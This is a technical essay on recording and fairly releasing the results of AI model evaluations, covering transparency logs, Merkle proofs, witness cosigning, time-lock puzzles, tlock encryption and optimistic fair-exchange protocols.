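*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a comparable record for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. When the agency adopts the policy, it signs a manifest containing the hashes of its approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, and stores it in a public log, so it can't quietly redefine the correct set-up later. After each evaluation, the enclave signs a bundle that links the application, the configuration and the output, with a time stamp from an outside authority.

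Bicakci warns that an agency that maintains its own manifest has a conflict of interest, and would prefer an independent custodian. The same applies to a developer or evaluator who keeps the only record of a test.

### Recording that a run has started

The signed bundle in Bicakci's design exists only once the model has produced an output, so a run that somebody stops halfway produces no bundle. To make such a run visible, the enclave has to record its start:

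1. The enclave starts up and creates a new key pair.
2. It sends the log an entry with its public key, the run number and the commitments, signed by itself and both parties.
3. It waits for proof that the entry is in the log before it accepts any questions.
4. When the run ends, it adds a second entry with a commitment to the result.

If the developer's 20% model passes on its fifth attempt, readers will find four starts without results and know that its chance of passing within five attempts was 58%, not the 16% chance for a single attempt. The host can't reuse an old proof because every restart brings a new key. A start without a result shows that a run stopped, but not who stopped it.

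### What happened when heart trials had to register

Medicine has some experience of requiring researchers to declare their plans publicly. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only two (8%) found a benefit. If the chance of finding a benefit had not changed, a gap that large would arise about once in 2,000 times.

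Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, almost half the trials might have reported a success.

The study is observational, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. No trial before 2000 was registered in advance and every later one was, so the drop could also have come from other changes around that time. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more closely involved in running its trials. A switch to tougher comparisons is a less likely explanation, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo.

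Late registration is another weakness. Twelve of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they must have been registered after work had begun. The parties to an evaluation can avoid this problem by recording its terms before anyone could know the result.

The trials also offer little evidence about unreported runs, because researchers published 88% of the trials in the sample. They are mainly evidence about the freedom to decide what counts as success after seeing the data. In an evaluation, the equivalent is choosing the grading code and the pass limit after seeing the results.

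### How a log proves what it contains

A registry is useful only if nobody can quietly edit it. A transparency log is an append-only public record in which readers can detect deletions and alterations. It relies on a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes built on top of the entries. With eight entries, d₁ to d₈, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | R = H(1 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈) |
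| Groups of four | h₁₋₄ = H(1 ‖ h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(1 ‖ h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈) |
| Pairs | h₁₂ = H(1 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂), then h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈ |
| Single entries | h₁ = H(0 ‖ d₁), then h₂ to h₈ |

The leading 0 and 1 distinguish entries from combined hashes, so nobody can pass one off as the other. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and the signed result is called a checkpoint. Changing any entry would change the root.

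Suppose entry 3 records the start of a run. To prove that it is in the log, the operator sends the evaluator an inclusion proof consisting of the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The evaluator hashes the entry to get h₃, then combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, with h₁₂ to get h₁₋₄, and with h₅₋₈ to get the root. If this root matches the one in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

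A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the evaluator kept a checkpoint of the log at six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The evaluator combines the first two to rebuild the old root and all three to rebuild the new one. If the operator had deleted entry 3 in the meantime, h₁₋₄ would be different, and no set of hashes could produce both roots. The evaluator needs to keep only the last checkpoint it saw.

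### Two logs for two readers

A dishonest operator can get around both proofs with a split-view attack, showing the evaluator a log with four failed starts and the developer's customers a log without them. Each log is consistent with its own earlier versions, so each reader's checks succeed. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that this attack defeats their standard's auditing methods, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) adds that the operator may be innocent, because someone who stole its signing keys could do the same.

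Readers can expose the attack by comparing checkpoints, but they have to find each other first. Two different roots for the same number of entries can't both be right, and *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) points out that the signatures on them identify the log as responsible.

Witnesses compare a log's checkpoints on readers' behalf. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. In *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020), each witness signs separately, without communicating with the others. Readers collect the signatures and decide how many they need and from which witnesses.

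If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, any two conflicting checkpoints must have at least 2q − n signers in common. An honest witness never signs both, so a split view needs at least that many dishonest witnesses. With 15 witnesses and 11 required signatures, it takes seven. However, a high threshold also means that a few absent witnesses can halt the log, in this case five. According to *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, up to 1,000 witnesses in a network of more than 3,000 could collude without being able to split or rewrite the log.

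These figures assume that everyone relies on the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs digital signatures, noted that if two readers trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log could show each set a different tree without anyone noticing.

The witnesses also have to be independent of each other. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 purpose-built devices held by trusted custodians around the world. A single team, TrustFabric, operates the network and backs it with its own reputation, and Transparency.dev wants more independent operators to join.

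### Certificate Transparency

The web has used tamper-evident logs for years. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to that site. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency after intruders used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue false certificates.

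Certificate authorities now send new certificates to public logs. Each log replies with a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack at least two such promises, according to Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*. Customers, regulators and treaty partners could likewise ignore any score without proof that the evaluation's start was recorded.

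In September 2015, Google found in the logs a preliminary certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec's subsidiary Thawte had issued it, and Symantec attributed it to internal testing. Symantec's first review counted 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google then found more by searching the logs, and the total eventually reached thousands, mostly for domains that nobody had registered. A developer's count of its failed runs could also be too low, and a log would let outsiders check it.

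The discovery depended on Google looking for its own name. Laurie and colleagues stress that logs don't themselves detect bad certificates and rely on interested parties to watch for them. Somebody would have to watch an evaluation log too, and its entries would have to identify the developer clearly enough for that person to count the developer's runs.

Laurie and colleagues calculate that when a log only promises to include a certificate, a bad one can be in use for up to twice the permitted delay, or two days at the usual setting, before anyone can find it in the log. A whole evaluation could start and fail in that time, so the enclave should wait for an inclusion proof. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, describes newer logs whose users check inclusion proofs instead of promises. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, would build the inclusion proof and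 the signatures of outside checkers into the certificate.

### Confidential ledgers and signed statements

Even if every entry in a public log contains only commitments, rivals could see when and how often a developer is being tested. A confidential ledger hides this by keeping the record inside enclaves, where entries can be encrypted and their existence and order can still be proved.

The Confidential Consortium Framework, open-source software from Microsoft, is one way to build such a ledger. Several machines, called nodes, each run the same program in an enclave and keep a copy of the ledger. An entry becomes final once a majority of the nodes have stored it. The nodes regularly sign the root of a Merkle tree over all the entries, so a party can get a receipt made up of an inclusion proof and a signature. The members of the consortium vote on changes such as new software or new members.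 Microsoft also runs Azure Confidential Ledger, a service built on this framework, for customers who don't want to operate the nodes themselves.

The framework's method for keeping the copies in agreement tolerates crashed nodes but relies on the enclaves to stop nodes from sending false data. Someone with a stolen attestation key might be able to add a malicious node. If the evaluation runs on the same type of chip as the log, one flaw could compromise both the test and its record. Bicakci suggests using enclaves from more than one manufacturer when the stakes are high.

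The parties also need a common format for their records. Several standards address the same need for software suppliers, who have to tell customers how they built a program. In the in-toto format, a signed statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim of a stated type about it. SLSA defines claims of this kind about where a program's source code came from and which system built it. The IETF's SCITT project describes a service that logs signed statements and returns receipts, which anyone can check later without contacting the service. An evaluation could use the same pattern, with signed statements that identify the model by its commitment and make claims such as "run 3 started".

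### Who has to be honest

In the simplest scheme, which needs no log, both parties sign the terms and every start notice, and each keeps a copy. If the developer later denies that a run took place, the evaluator can produce the developer's signature. But this doesn't protect outsiders if the two parties agree to hide a run, which could happen if the developer is paying the evaluator.

| Design | The record is reliable if | Who can stop new entries |
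|---|---|---|
| Signed copies | At least one party is willing to reveal the run | Either party |
| Log with one operator | The operator shows everyone the same log | The operator |
| Log with n witnesses, q signatures required | Fewer than 2q − n witnesses are dishonest | The operator, or more than n − q witnesses |
| Confidential ledger | The enclaves and their attestation keys are secure | Whoever runs at least half the nodes |

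Two states are unlikely to accept a log that only one of them controls. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that independent log operators could act as witnesses for each other, and states could do the same. Each state would run a log, and the enclave would wait until its start entry was in both. If every checkpoint needed both states' signatures, neither could deceive the other, but either could block new checkpoints by refusing to sign.

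Adding two neutral witnesses and requiring three of the four signatures on each checkpoint would prevent one silent state from stopping the log. It would also prevent one dishonest state from splitting the log, because any two conflicting checkpoints would have at least two signers in common. A state that won over one of the neutral witnesses could still stop or split the log.

### What no log can do

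A log can't force anyone to record an event. The developer can test its model privately on its own questions, or refuse to start the enclave. The browsers' rule works because websites need certificates that browsers accept. It wouldn't pressure a developer who would rather have no result. As host, that developer could also block the enclave's connection to the log.

A log also can't prove that an entry is true. Witnesses check that entries are only added, never changed or removed, but according to Transparency.dev, they don't examine what the entries contain. If anyone could add a start notice, an evaluator could add false ones to make it look as if the developer had repeatedly quit evaluations. Requiring signatures from both parties and the enclave prevents this, as long as the attestation is genuine.

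A log can't force anyone to release a result. It may hold a commitment to the score, but that is useless to an evaluator who doesn't have the score, and the enclave's copy disappears when the host switches off the machine. Some encryption schemes avoid this problem by using publication in a log to unlock the result.

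## Encryption that releases results on publication or at a set time

An encrypted score, unlike a commitment, can give the evaluator the result if the evaluator can eventually decrypt it. The enclave can therefore first give both parties an encrypted result that can be decrypted only after an event neither party can cause in secret, such as the publication of a particular string or the arrival of a particular time.

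### Publishing a token to read the result

In the 2017 protocol of Choudhuri and colleagues, a party has to post a string, the release token, on a public board before it can read the result. Any append-only public record that gives out signed proofs of posting can serve as the board. With a developer and an evaluator, the version for parties with enclaves works like this:

1. Each party loads the same small program into its own enclave. The enclaves check each other's attestations and set up an encrypted channel.
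2. Each party picks a random half of a decryption key and a random half of the token, and gives both to its enclave. The enclaves exchange the halves. Each enclave can now compute the full key and the hash of the full token, but each party still knows only its own halves.
3. The parties jointly compute the result, which comes out encrypted under the full key.
4. Each party sends the other its half of the token.
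5. One of them combines the halves, posts the token and gets back a proof of posting.
6. Each party gives its enclave the ciphertext, the token and the proof, and the enclave decrypts the result.

The enclave in step 6 makes three checks. For a token τ with the expected hash h, posted as entry number j with proof σ, it requires

H(τ) = h, Verify(*pk*₍board₎, j ‖ τ, σ) = valid, and J ≤ j ≤ J + w

where J and w set a window of permitted entry numbers. Whoever wants to read the result therefore has to put the token where the other party can copy it.

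| When a party quits | What the quitter has | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | Nothing, since no result exists | Nobody |
| Step 3, after receiving the ciphertext but before the other party does | The ciphertext and half the token. The other party, with no ciphertext, never sends its half | Nobody |
| Step 4, after receiving the other half but sending nothing, or junk | The ciphertext and the whole token | Nobody if the quitter doesn't post the token, both if it does |
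| After step 5 | The result | Both |

The token has to be random and in two parts because a party may quit in step 3. If both parties knew the token from the start, a developer could take the ciphertext, block the evaluator's copy and post the token. The evaluator would then see the token on the board but have no ciphertext to open with it.

Without the window in step 4, an evaluator who had sent its half could never be sure that the run was over, because the developer might post the token months later. Once the board has passed entry J + w with no token posted, neither party can obtain the result.

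Unlike the countdown between two enclaves, this scheme does not give a party that quits a nine-hour lead, but a developer who expects to fail can still refuse to post the token or stop the run in step 3.

Cryptography is too slow to run a large model in step 3, so an evaluation enclave could do that step and send both parties the ciphertext. Secrecy would then depend on the chip too. A host who blocked the evaluator's copy would gain nothing, because the evaluator would keep its half of the token.

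If both parties follow the protocol, they can skip the board. The computation also produces a second ciphertext under an ordinary key that is split into two halves, and the parties swap these halves after swapping the token. If one party quits during this swap, the other just has to use the board. This shortcut doesn't suit rivals who want a public trace of every completed run.

### What the board has to guarantee

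The prototype used Bitcoin as the board and Intel's SGX for the enclaves. Bitcoin let a payer attach up to 40 bytes of data to a payment, exactly the length of the 320-bit token. On a desktop processor, the main enclave took an average of 1.18 seconds to start and about 0.04 seconds to decrypt a result, presuming the times are in seconds, since the paper's table gives no unit. Encrypting the result inside the joint computation added a fraction of a second with up to six parties.

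The sample computation was only a search through a list of at most 1,000 items, and the tests ran on Bitcoin's test network, which produces blocks quickly. The enclave accepted a token only when it saw six consecutive blocks, starting with the one that held the token. On the main network, six blocks take about an hour.

The protocol is fair only if nobody can erase an entry or forge a proof of posting. On Bitcoin, the proof consists of computing work, so a developer could secretly compute six blocks that contain the token, show them to its own enclave and never publish them. Choudhuri and colleagues put the cost at about $28,000 per block in July 2017, or $168,000 for six, which is little to a developer who would lose $1 billion by failing. Someone with 1% of the network's computing power would need about 100 hours to compute the six blocks. An enclave with a trusted clock could require the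 blocks within roughly the time the whole network needs to compute them, so a forger would need most of the network's power.

A log with signed entries avoids this problem. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest putting the token into a certificate request to Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that submits its certificates to a public log. To rule out a split view, the enclave should require an inclusion proof and a checkpoint signed by several independent witnesses. If it instead accepted the log's promise to include the certificate, the developer could read the result a day before the evaluator saw the token.

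### Doing without the enclaves

Choudhuri and colleagues also give a version that uses witness encryption, without an enclave to protect the key. In witness encryption, the sender encrypts a message to a mathematical statement instead of a person, and anyone who has a witness, data that proves the statement, can decrypt it. In this version, the statement is that the board holds the right token at an entry between J and J + w, and the witness is the token together with the board's signature.

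The standard security definition for witness encryption covers only false statements, which have no witness. The statement here is always true, because a valid token and signature exist even if nobody has found them. Choudhuri and colleagues address this by requiring a board that can produce only one valid signature per entry. This leaves at most w + 1 witnesses, few enough for the standard definition to suffice. With ordinary signatures, such as those of today's certificate logs, they have to assume a stronger form of witness encryption.

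The known constructions of witness encryption used multilinear maps, which Choudhuri and colleagues found quite inefficient in 2017. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler wrote in *tlock* (2023) that nobody had yet constructed such maps securely. Witness encryption therefore shows that results could be released through a board without special hardware, but the parties can't use it for a real evaluation.

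### One enclave, or several boards

Gaddam and colleagues describe a variant in which only one party has an enclave, which suits an evaluation on the developer's machine. The enclave computes the score, encrypts it with the evaluator's public key and gives the developer only this ciphertext. The developer posts the ciphertext on the board and shows the enclave proof of posting. The enclave reveals the developer's copy of the score only after it receives this proof. The evaluator reads the ciphertext from the board and decrypts it on an ordinary computer.

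Gaddam and colleagues point out that the party with the enclave can prevent the computation but can't get the output alone. The variant also removes most of the benefit of rolling an enclave back to hide a bad run, because every score the developer has seen is already on the board for the evaluator to decrypt.

Their main subject is parties who don't all share one board. Firms may prefer a private ledger for legal or regulatory reasons, and an outsider has little reason to trust a proof signed by that ledger's members. Suppose a developer, an evaluator and a regulator should all receive the score, and each pair has its own ledger. If each party is supposed to post its token on both of its ledgers, the developer can cheat by posting only on the ledger it shares with the evaluator. The evaluator then has all three tokens and the regulator only two.

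Gaddam and colleagues solve this by splitting the result into three pieces, one per party, and opening them in a fixed order. Suppose the developer and the evaluator conspire against the regulator. They have two pieces and need the regulator's, which they can open only through the ledger that one of them shares with the regulator. The enclave opens it only in exchange for their two pieces, and the same step delivers those pieces to the regulator. Two of the three parties need enclaves, and each of those two must share a ledger with everyone else.

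### Puzzles that take a fixed amount of work

Release through a board fails if nobody posts the token. If both parties instead hold a ciphertext that opens after a set time, each can read the result without the other's cooperation.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed hiding the key behind a calculation that a person can't speed up by buying more computers. To lock a message for T seconds against a solver who can do S squarings per second, the creator does the following:

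1. Pick two large secret primes p and q, and publish n = pq.
2. Set t = T × S.
3. Encrypt the message under a random key K.
4. Pick a random number a and publish C = K + a^(2^t) mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n.

The solver starts with a and squares it t times, taking the remainder modulo n each time, then subtracts the result from C to get K. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the sequence. The creator knows p and q, so it can calculate φ = (p − 1)(q − 1), reduce the exponent to e = 2^t mod φ, and compute a^e mod n directly.

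For example, with p = 5, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The creator calculates φ = 40, reduces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 24, and needs only 2²⁴ mod 55, which is also 16. With primes of practical size, t can be in the trillions, and the creator still finishes almost at once. An enclave could create the puzzle, hand it to both parties and erase the primes.

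Unlike releasing a key bit by bit, a time-lock puzzle gives no advantage to a developer with 100,000 processors. But the solver's machine must run continuously, and an evaluator who waits a week before starting gets the result a week late. Rivest and colleagues thought the method might work best for puzzles that take less than a month to solve.

### The 35-year puzzle that lasted 20

In 1999 Rivest created a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and meant it to last another 35 years. In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he explained how he had estimated the work required. A computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings per second in Java. He assumed that speeds would grow by 22% a year until 2012 and 7.5% a year after that, about 65-fold in all, which gave a total of roughly 80 trillion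 squarings.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in April 2019. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that it took him three years and three months. He used a consumer Intel processor, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. He must have averaged about 780,000 squarings per second, about 12 times the rate Rivest's assumptions imply for 2019. A second team finished the following month after two months of computing on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for a single task.

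Neither solver found a way around the squarings. Rivest said that each squaring had become much faster than he had predicted, through advances in hardware and software. His replacement puzzle has a longer, 3,072-bit modulus and requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) describes smaller "milestone" versions, which should give early warning if squaring speeds up again. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives the new puzzle's expected lifetime as at least 15 years.

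An evaluation wouldn't need a lock that lasts for decades, so a bad forecast of hardware progress would do less harm. A difference in speed between two solvers working at the same time is a more serious problem. Rivest and colleagues argued in 1996 that consumer hardware was within a small constant factor of what large intelligence agencies had. In 2019 the FPGA was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's processor. At that ratio, a puzzle that kept an evaluator's computer busy for a week would take a well-equipped developer less than nine hours.

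### Encrypting to a future signature

Rivest and colleagues also described an alternative that needs no long calculation. Trusted agents each publish a new secret at regular intervals, and the sender splits the key so that a chosen number of agents' future secrets will recover it. Gailly and colleagues built a modern version on drand, software that produces public random numbers and is run by the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations. In 2023 the League had 23 nodes, and every 30 seconds at least 13 of them together signed the current round number.

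The scheme, tlock, treats the signature on a round number as a decryption key for that round. The nodes hold shares of a secret s that no machine has ever held whole. The public key is P = sG, where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, and the signature on round ρ is sH(ρ), where the hash H(ρ) is another point. The scheme relies on a pairing, a function e with the property that e(xA, yB) = e(A, B)ˣʸ. To lock a message until round ρ, the enclave picks a random number r, publishes rG and scrambles the message with the left-hand side of

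e(P, H(ρ))ʳ = e(G, H(ρ))ʳˢ = e(rG, sH(ρ))

The enclave can compute the left-hand side immediately, but a reader can compute the right-hand side only after the League has published sH(ρ). The node operators don't need to know that anyone is using their signatures this way, and the nodes do no extra work however many messages are waiting.

Gailly and colleagues report that the slowest operation in their software took 38 milliseconds. Everyone with the ciphertext can open it at the same moment, so faster hardware gives no advantage. But the parties have to trust the League, because any 13 colluding nodes could sign a future round today and read everything locked to it without anyone else noticing. If 11 nodes stopped responding, the remaining 12 couldn't sign.

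Gailly and colleagues also describe a network that signs both conditions and times. A string might state that a particular entry is in a particular log, and the nodes would sign it only after checking that it was true. This would serve the same purpose as witness encryption using existing tools, but someone would have to run a network that makes these checks, since the League's nodes sign only round numbers.

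### Commitments that somebody else can open

Boneh and Naor's *Timed Commitments* (2000), which Choudhuri and colleagues count among the gradual-release methods, combines a time-lock puzzle with a commitment. If the committing party refuses to open its commitment, the recipient can force it open by doing a known number of squarings.

A timed commitment would help when one side already has the result. Suppose the rules give the score to the evaluator first and require it to post a timed commitment to the score at once. If the evaluator dislikes the score and stops responding, the developer can still recover it by computing for, say, a week. With an ordinary commitment, the developer could not recover the score without the evaluator's help.

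The recipient needs to know beforehand that the forced opening will reveal a real score. Rivest and colleagues acknowledge that in their scheme using agents, an observer can't tell whether a locked message is junk until it opens. If the enclave creates the lock, its attestation assures the recipient that the score inside is real.

### Delivering the ciphertext

Neither a time-lock puzzle nor tlock ensures that both parties get the ciphertext. A developer who hosts the enclave could keep the locked result, block the evaluator's copy and read the score alone when the lock opens. The lock does force the developer to decide whether to block the copy before it knows the score. If the evaluator records a failed run whenever no ciphertext arrives within an hour, a developer who withholds it until the score is readable will miss the deadline. Full fairness requires posting the ciphertext on a public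 board, as in the one-enclave design.

| Method | The result opens when | What would open it early | What would keep it shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token on a board | Somebody posts the token | A forged proof of posting | Nobody posts before the window closes |
| Time-lock puzzle | Somebody completes the squarings | Much faster hardware, or factoring n | Nobody does the work |
| tlock | The network signs the chosen round | 13 of the 23 nodes colluding | 11 nodes failing, or the network closing |

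### Objections to automatic disclosure

Automatic disclosure means that people cannot change their minds about releasing a result, even for a good reason. Suppose a developer discovers, two days before the release date, that a bug in the grading code counted refusals as harmful answers. With tlock, even the party that encrypted the score cannot stop its release. A correction posted on the same log would help, but some readers will see only the wrong figure.

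A false score does less damage if only the two parties can read it. Gailly and colleagues point out that a message's readership can be limited by encrypting it with an ordinary public key before applying the time lock. The enclave could encrypt the score once for the developer and once for the evaluator, then time-lock both ciphertexts. On the release date anyone can remove the time lock, but only those two can read the score, so they can deal with any bug that made it false before publishing anything. They can also agree to hide a bad score. If a regulator is supposed to know the outcome, the enclave should encrypt a third copy for it.

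Releasing dangerous details is a bigger worry than releasing wrong figures. The answers to test questions about chemical weapons could help someone build one, and encryption that unlocks automatically would make those answers public permanently. The enclave should therefore encrypt only aggregate scores this way, such as the number of harmful answers in each category. Criminals could use even aggregate scores to choose which model to try, which is another argument for the inner layer.

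Locking only aggregates requires the enclave to do the grading. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff graded the decrypted answers, so the enclave never had a score to lock. A test graded this way would have to lock the answers themselves, with an inner layer of encryption that only AVERI can remove, and then rely on AVERI to report the score.

The network could also shut down before reaching the round a ciphertext is locked to, which would leave the ciphertext locked, though a one-day lock needs the network to run for only one more day. Drand announced in July 2023 that it was retiring one of its networks, fastnet, and put a replacement into service that October. The current version of *future drand*, a project that builds on these signatures, expires if drand migrates or halts, according to the project. The League appears to be running well. Gailly and colleagues reported no downtime between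 August 2020 and early 2023, and a grant page, the League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, describes maintenance planned through the end of 2026.

Parties who don't want to rely on one network can split the key among several. Requiring signatures from two networks protects against one that colludes, but either could then block the release. Accepting either signature prevents this, but then one colluding network could release the results early. If any two signatures from three independent networks are enough, one network can collude or disappear without doing harm.

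A quantum computer could break tlock's encryption. This hardly matters for the outer layer of a one-day lock, which is due to open anyway. But the inner layer is public after the release date, and people can store it for decades. If its contents will still be dangerous then, it needs encryption that resists quantum computers.

### A run that stops before anything leaves

All these methods work only after a ciphertext has left the enclave. If the host switches the machine off before then, a board, puzzle or network has nothing to release. If the enclave sends its only ciphertext at the end of a ten-hour test, the host has ten hours to switch the machine off.

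The enclave can shorten that period by locking a running count after every 50 prompts, with a release date later than the planned end of the run. It would continue only after it had proof that the latest count was in the log. A host who stopped a 400-prompt run after 300 prompts would then leave six locked counts behind, and the last would predict the final score to within about 1.2 percentage points for a model with a true rate of 20%. The developer couldn't use the counts to decide when to stop, because they would still be locked. The parties would have to agree in advance that an accidental crash also releases the counts.

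A developer who already knows its model will fail can still stop the machine during the first 50 prompts. The log then contains only a notice that the run started.

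## Fair exchange with a third party who acts only in disputes

Two parties alone cannot guarantee a fair result, but an enclave can encrypt the result so that a third party can release it if one side quits. A time lock opens on schedule whatever has happened, while a third party can wait to see whether one side quits. Designers have to decide how much work and trust to give the third party.

In the simplest design, a mediator handles every exchange, receiving both parties' items, checking them and passing them on. The mediator must always be online, and no exchange can proceed if it fails. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, instead call on the third party only when somebody cheats or crashes. They call this an optimistic protocol, following a 1997 paper by Asokan, Schunter and Waidner. Because the third party has less work, it is cheaper to keep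 backup copies of the service and more practical to split it among several machines.

### Four messages and two ways out

Suppose the developer and the evaluator want to sign the terms of an evaluation, and neither wants to be bound while the other is still free. Shmatikov and Mitchell, in *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol*, describe how the contract-signing protocol of Asokan and colleagues does this. The developer picks a secret random number N₁ and the evaluator picks N₂. Then they exchange four messages:

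1. The developer sends m₁, a signed message containing the terms, the name of the third party and the hash H(N₁).
2. The evaluator sends m₂, a signed message containing m₁ and the hash H(N₂).
3. The developer sends N₁.
4. The evaluator sends N₂.

The finished contract consists of m₁, N₁, m₂ and N₂. The signed messages alone are only promises.

If something goes wrong, the developer can abort by sending the third party a signed cancellation request containing m₁, or either party can resolve by sending it both m₁ and m₂. The third party follows whichever request arrives first and gives the same answer to every later one. That answer is a signed abort notice if the first request was an abort, and otherwise a replacement contract, which the third party makes by countersigning m₁ and m₂. Both sides have agreed to treat the replacement as equal to the ordinary contract.

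| Last message sent | Who is left waiting | What that party can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Developer | Ask to abort |
| 2nd | Evaluator | Ask to resolve |
| 3rd | Developer | Ask to resolve |

The developer can't gain by aborting and then continuing the exchange. If it aborts after receiving m₂, the third party refuses to issue a replacement contract to anyone. The developer can then get a contract only by sending N₁ and hoping the evaluator sends N₂ in return. But N₁ completes the evaluator's contract, so only the developer takes a risk.

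This also means that an abort notice doesn't prove that the deal was cancelled, because a dishonest developer could hold both a notice and a valid contract. The developer can't count on being able to abort, either. Once the developer has sent m₁, the evaluator can write m₂, take both messages to the third party and get a replacement contract without replying to the developer. The evaluator has no right to abort, but it can ignore m₁.

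Four messages are the proven minimum for a fair two-party protocol of this kind. Shmatikov and Mitchell found a flaw in one four-message protocol using Murphi, a program that checks every state a small model of a system can reach. A dishonest party could obtain a valid contract inconsistent with the only one the third party would give the honest party. A small change to one message fixed this.

### Ending a run without a clock

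Earlier optimistic protocols relied on time-outs. Asokan and colleagues point out that a long time-out leaves one party waiting, while a short one exposes the other to cheating. Their protocols instead offer timeliness, meaning that each party can be sure of finishing in finite time and that its position won't become less fair afterwards. Either party can stop waiting at any point by going to the third party. The parties don't need synchronised clocks, but every message to and from the third party must eventually arrive.

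### Checking a sealed item

The third party can replace a missing contract by writing a new one, but it can't replace a bank's electronic cheque or the score from an evaluation. A party can instead encrypt such an item under the third party's public key and give the ciphertext to the other side as a deposit. If the item never arrives, the recipient gives the deposit to the third party to decrypt.

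Verifiable escrow lets the recipient check that a deposit is valid before giving up its own item, without being able to read the deposit. Asokan and colleagues first reduce the item to one missing number. A Schnorr signature, for example, consists of two numbers, c and z. The sender reveals c and u = gᶻ, where g is a public value and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The recipient can check that z would complete a valid signature, but can't feasibly calculate z from u.

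The sender then escrows z by repeating these steps, typically 40 times:

1. The sender picks a random number r, encrypts it for the third party, and sends a hash of the ciphertext together with gʳ.
2. The recipient tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the sender reveals everything it used in step 1, and the recipient checks that the ciphertext really contains r.
4. On tails, the sender reveals the ciphertext and the sum t = r + z. The recipient checks that gᵗ/u matches the gʳ in the hash.

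A sender who encrypts junk is caught if the coin lands heads, and one who encrypts r has given the recipient a usable deposit if it lands tails, because the third party can decrypt r and the recipient can compute z = t − r. To pass every check and still leave a worthless deposit, the sender would have to guess all 40 tosses, a chance of about one in a trillion. The proof takes about 4 kilobytes. Each deposit also carries a label stating the conditions for decryption, so that a recipient can't use it without giving up its own item.

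### Promises that outsiders can't verify

After the second message of the contract protocol, the developer holds the evaluator's signed promise and can still choose whether to abort. The developer could show the promise to a competing evaluator to get a better offer. A protocol is abuse-free if neither party can ever prove to an outsider that it can decide whether the contract goes ahead.

Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie introduced this idea in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing* (1999). In their protocol, the first two messages carry private contract signatures. In effect, the evaluator's promise proves that either the evaluator signed it or the developer made it up. The developer knows it didn't make it up, but an outsider can't tell. The evaluator can later convert the promise into an ordinary signature, and so can the third party if the evaluator goes silent.

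Abuse-freeness hides the advantage but doesn't remove it. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues) proves that in any fair, timely, optimistic protocol, a party who waits before calling the third party gives the other side some control over the outcome. In its example, a broker agrees to sell shares, then looks for a cheaper supplier while the buyer waits for the last message rather than calling the third party. If the broker doesn't find one, it falsely reports that the buyer never replied and aborts.

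The third party may also cheat. Accountability means that anyone harmed by its misconduct can prove it. Garay and colleagues offer a version in which a signature converted by the third party looks different from one converted by the signer. With this version, if one side holds an abort notice and the other holds a contract that the third party converted, the third party must have cheated. In their other version the two conversions look the same, which suits signatories who fear bad publicity if people learn that the third party had to step in. An evaluation that others will rely on should use the first version.

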